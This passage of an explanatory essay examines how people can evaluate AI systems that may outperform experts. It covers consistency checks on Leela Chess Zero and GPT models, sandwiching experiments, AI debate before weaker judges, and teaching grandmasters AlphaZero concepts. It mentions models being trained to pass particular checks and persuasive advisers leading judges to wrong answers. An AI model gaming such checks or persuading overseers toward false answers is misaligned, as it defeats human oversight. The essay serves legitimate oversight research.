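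A study that returns disagreements to experts can come closer to those conditions by limiting the machine to one or two claims, each with its source, and giving the experts enough time to read them. It can also ask the experts again some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues asked their listeners again, after a median of ten months for most of them, and found that the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An oncologist who switched because of a trial can reread it and should reach the same conclusion, while one who switched because of a good argument may return to the original answer. The most direct test is to give a random half of the experts only the source, without the argument. If they adopt fewer of the machine's wrong answers than the other half but just as many of its right ones, the argument was misleading people and the source was enough.

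## What can be tested when experts cannot follow the machine's evidence

An oncologist can reread a clinical trial, but she can't check a treatment recommendation based on a pattern in millions of patient records that nobody can put into words. Whether she accepts it depends mostly on how much she trusts the machine. She will then adopt right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so her adoption rate is almost no evidence of whether the machine is right. If no later event shows which answers were right either, none of the methods described so far can establish whether the machine outperforms the experts.

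*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. Researchers working on this problem look for something people can still check, such as whether the machine's answers contradict one another.

### Contradictory answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general way to find a model's errors without knowing the correct answers. The researcher finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the model's answers break that relation. For example, nobody knows what the men's 100-metre record will be in 2036, but it can't be slower than the record in 2032. If a model forecasts a slower time for 2036 than for 2032, at least one of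 the two forecasts is wrong.

The size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the error. If a machine gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the two figures total 120%, so at least one of them is 10 or more points too high. If a machine answers pairs of yes-or-no questions that must have the same answer, and contradicts itself on 8% of the pairs, one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 4% of all its answers are wrong.

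Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position can't affect who should win, so the rating should stay the same.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
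| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move gave White an opportunity for checkmate. Even an amateur who couldn't find a better move could see from the two numbers that something was wrong.

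The same method works where there is no agreed right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a long-outdated language model, whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pair of decisions, even though people may disagree about who deserves bail.

Contradictions prove that a machine makes mistakes, but not that it makes more mistakes than experts do. The chess engine Leela contradicts itself and still outplays every grandmaster. Experts contradict themselves too. The doctors who graded retinal photographs often gave the same image a different grade the second time. Most image-reading programs would repeat the first grade every time, so they would be more consistent than the doctors even if their grades were poor.

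Consistent answers are even weaker evidence. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question will never contradict themselves about an event and its opposite, even if they know nothing about either. Errors that a machine shares with experts are also usually consistent, because they come from a rule. For example, a machine that has learned from radiologists to mistake faint shadows for healthy tissue will do so even if someone rotates the image or rewords the question.

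A developer can also train or instruct a model to pass a particular check. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between such pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious contradictions between reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The checks are therefore most informative when the developer has not seen them in advance. Testers can also search for contradictions deliberately. A program that used an evolutionary algorithm to find chess positions that provoke them found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as random sampling did.

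### Testing a review method one level down

When nobody can check the answers that experts reach with a machine's help, researchers can still test the same kind of help on people who know less and have experts mark their answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it *sandwiching* because the machine's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. The participants may question the machine as they like but may not consult an expert. If they reliably reach the experts' answers, the same method might let experts reach answers beyond their own knowledge.

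Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used published answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, or from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story. They could talk to a language model that often made mistakes.

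| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. Several said they asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. Others said they learned to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY, participants reported asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story for it.

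The less encouraging result is that the participants were overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 were wrong. In this experiment, the answer key exposed the mistakes. A panel of oncologists using the same method on questions beyond their knowledge would have no key, so they couldn't tell such wrong answers from the right ones given with equal confidence.

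The experiment was also easier than the real problem. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, though this seems to have helped little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. The researchers also dropped one of the five original participants from each test for scoring far higher than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). This was reasonable because the design needs people who know less than the model, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

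The larger doubt is whether success on questions that experts can answer predicts success on questions that they cannot. The model had been trained on a great deal of text by people who knew the subjects in MMLU, and Bowman and colleagues point out that questions of this kind are common on the web. No text contains answers that no expert knows, so a review method that works by drawing expert knowledge out of a model may fail when those answers are needed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a basic difficulty with all such methods, because people struggle to judge performance on the tasks for which they need the method, and so struggle to verify that it works.

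Using experts as markers also brings back shared error. Suppose specialists mark general practitioners' reviews of a machine's diagnoses. If a review method leads the general practitioners to make the same mistakes as the specialists, those mistakes will be marked as correct. The test should therefore use cases with outcomes that neither group supplied, wherever such cases exist.

### Debate before a less informed judge

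A judge who can't check a machine's evidence may still be able to follow a criticism of it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, since the debater arguing for the correct answer only has to find the weakest step in the opponent's case and show it to the judge.

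Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser is therefore right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate, as expected from the persuasion results in the previous section.

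*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results on debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates about QuALITY stories did not help people answer better. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found no consistent gain over letting the judge answer alone. This matters for the oncologist because her difficulty is a pattern that no one can describe, rather than a hidden document, so a debater has no passage to quote to her as it would from a story.

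Two recent experiments with human judges had more favourable results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate but fell by 1.3% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known topics in science and technology, each writing three messages of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

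| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4B), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but more than half of it could have come from a debate that merely shook the judges' false beliefs and left them guessing. There were two possible answers, so guessing would have raised their score to 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so their true final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, and the 57.6% alone does not show that they did better than guessing. The weighted vote, at 65.3%, does look better than guessing. High confidence was again an imperfect guide to accuracy,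 as a quarter of the judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong.

Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and seriously harmed the performance of Gemma, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate, but its decline could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games, debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

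Discussion among the judges usually did not make them more accurate than the debate alone. In groups of people, accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, largely because judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer whether or not their own was right. Discussion did help panels of seven AI judges drawn from several models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because discussion can raise or lower accuracy, researchers should record each reviewer's verdict before it begins.

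Debate also has a weakness that these experiments could not reveal, because the debaters in each of them had access to the truth in some form. Suppose both debaters are copies of a model that has learned a mistake from the profession. One is assigned the correct answer but has no good arguments for it, while the other can cite every textbook. The judge will probably choose the textbook answer. If nobody has thought of the correct answer, neither debater will defend it. Using debaters with different training, such as one trained on experts' writing and one on outcomes, would reduce the danger.

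### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

If experts improve after studying a machine's answers, that is a better sign that it knows something they don't. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a chess program that became far stronger than any person by playing only against itself.

They first had to find something to teach. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of internal numbers. When the program compares possible continuations, it prefers one and rejects others. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v, as sparse as possible, such that

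v · (numbers along the preferred line) ≥ v · (numbers along a rejected line)

at every step. Such a set of weights may correspond to an idea that made AlphaZero prefer the line, such as giving up material to restrict the opponent's pieces. The team called it a *concept*, and searched for concepts only in positions where AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker version of it disagreed on the best move.

The researchers filtered the candidate concepts for usefulness and novelty. To test usefulness, they taught each concept to a much earlier version of the network by showing it examples, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns found in human games could describe them as well as patterns found in AlphaZero's own games did.

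Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took a three-stage test. They solved puzzles built from several concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then, without help, solved new puzzles built from the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Chose AlphaZero's move before | Chose AlphaZero's move after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

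The percentages match 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the other, which would make 13 of 52 correct before and 24 of 52 after. That improvement is probably more than chance, provided the second set of puzzles was no easier than the first. Nobody checked this by giving some players the two sets in reverse order, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles for the same time. The players also didn't learn everything. One found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, then rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

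If a grandmaster can find AlphaZero's move in a new position without consulting the program, that is better evidence than agreement with a move the program has already shown. A grandmaster who sees the move and calls it clever may be deferring to a famous program. Finding the move unaided requires understanding something that carries over from one position to another. Indecision, politeness or an argument that is persuasive only about one position can't produce that result.

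However, "correct" in this test meant AlphaZero's own choice, so the scores show that the players came to agree with it more. People can learn a false rule as well as a true one. If radiologists learned from a machine's readings that faint shadows are harmless, they would match the machine more often on new scans and miss more pneumonia. Checking whether the lesson was true requires a measure independent of both the machine and the people who learned from it.

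Chess has such a measure in the results of games. AlphaZero's results had already shown that it was stronger than any person, so a player who comes to play more like it has very likely improved. The grandmasters could also have played games before and after the lessons, although detecting a small gain would take a great many games. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

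In medicine, teaching is a useful test when outcomes exist for only some kinds of case, because an evaluator with plenty of outcomes could use them to score the machine directly. A researcher could have half of a group of doctors, chosen at random, study the machine's answers to cases that nobody can check, while the other half study answers from respected colleagues. Both groups would then judge, without help, related cases for which a laboratory result or a death certificate gives the answer. If the doctors taught by the machine do better, its uncheckable answers must have contained something true that their colleagues' answers lacked. If they do no better, the machine may still be right, because its knowledge may be impossible for people to use. For example, a grandmaster cannot learn to work through as many continuations as AlphaZero can.

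### Whether to defer to a machine nobody can check

When experts can neither follow a machine's reasons nor learn from them, they have to decide whether to accept its answers on trust. Philosophers have long discussed whether a layperson should accept a doctor's advice in the same way. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies their arguments to machines.

They disagree first about what an authority is. Lange attributes to Alvin Goldman the view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. A machine that only produced verdicts would not be an authority in this sense, however successful its record, though people could still rely on it as they rely on a thermometer. On the rival view, which Lange attributes to Rico Hauswald, an authority need only be better placed than others to supply reliable knowledge, so a machine could qualify on its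 results alone.

Philosophers also disagree about what you should do with an authority's verdict. Linda Zagzebski argues that the verdict should replace your own reasons, a position called *preemptionism*. The main argument for it, the track-record argument, is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement will tend to make you less accurate.

The argument's strength depends on how well people choose when to overrule the machine. Suppose a machine is right on 90 of 100 cases, an expert is right on 80, and they disagree on 20. The machine is right on 15 of those 20 cases and the expert on 5.

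| What the expert does in the 20 disagreements | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always defers | 90 |
| Never defers | 80 |
| Overrules the machine in half of them, at random | 85 |
| Overrules it in 4 of the 5 where the expert is right and 3 of the 15 where the machine is right | 91 |

Overruling the machine improves the result only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases where they do it. The doctors who looked for cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus kept their own answer in 204 disagreements with the AI and were right in 50 of them, about a quarter. They would have done better to defer every time. The emergency doctors who treated bleeding patients, by contrast, clearly knew something that the risk score left out.

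Lange rejects preemptionism for machines and defends a *total evidence* view, on which experts should treat a machine's verdict as a weighty reason and consider it alongside their other reasons. He argues that an opaque machine with a good record can seem infallible and gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human authority is out of their depth. A doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict is also left with no reasons at all, and may in time lose the skill to notice a mistake.

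In practice, Lange's rule is still to defer by default. The exceptions are when:

- the question lies outside the field in which the machine has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees;
- the expert has evidence that the machine plausibly did not consider.

The last exception is the easiest to apply. A doctor who knows that a patient takes blood thinners can check whether the machine had that fact, even without understanding its reasoning. Consistency checks help with the second exception, since anyone can recognise a contradiction without understanding its cause. A weak player would have been right to look again at Leela's rook move, despite the program's excellent record.

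The exception for a comparably reliable person who disagrees is harder to use in a dispute between a machine and a profession, because nobody has established whether the experts are comparably reliable. Experts who assume they are as reliable as the machine will never defer to it, and those who assume they are less reliable will accept every mistake it makes. The track-record argument has the same gap, because its premise is that the machine is right more often.

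So both sides need a record of the machine's performance, but they disagree about how much it must show. A preemptionist needs it to show that, in the relevant field, the machine is right more often than the person. Lange also asks for sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability and a way to detect when an exception applies. He expects few current systems to meet this standard easily, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

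When outcomes are unknown for the disputed cases, the machine's record has to come from other cases, which may differ from them. A machine that has been right on 95% of biopsied patients has no record on patients whom no doctor thought to test. Trusting it on those patients means assuming that its accuracy carries over to them, and that assumption is weakest for answers that depart furthest from what experts believe.

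A partial remedy is to test the machine on questions that divided or misled a profession twenty years ago and that later evidence has settled. Researchers would give it only what was known at the time and count how often it reaches the answer that proved right. Its training data must not contain the later answers, so if the model was trained on most of the internet, they would have to train a new one on older text.
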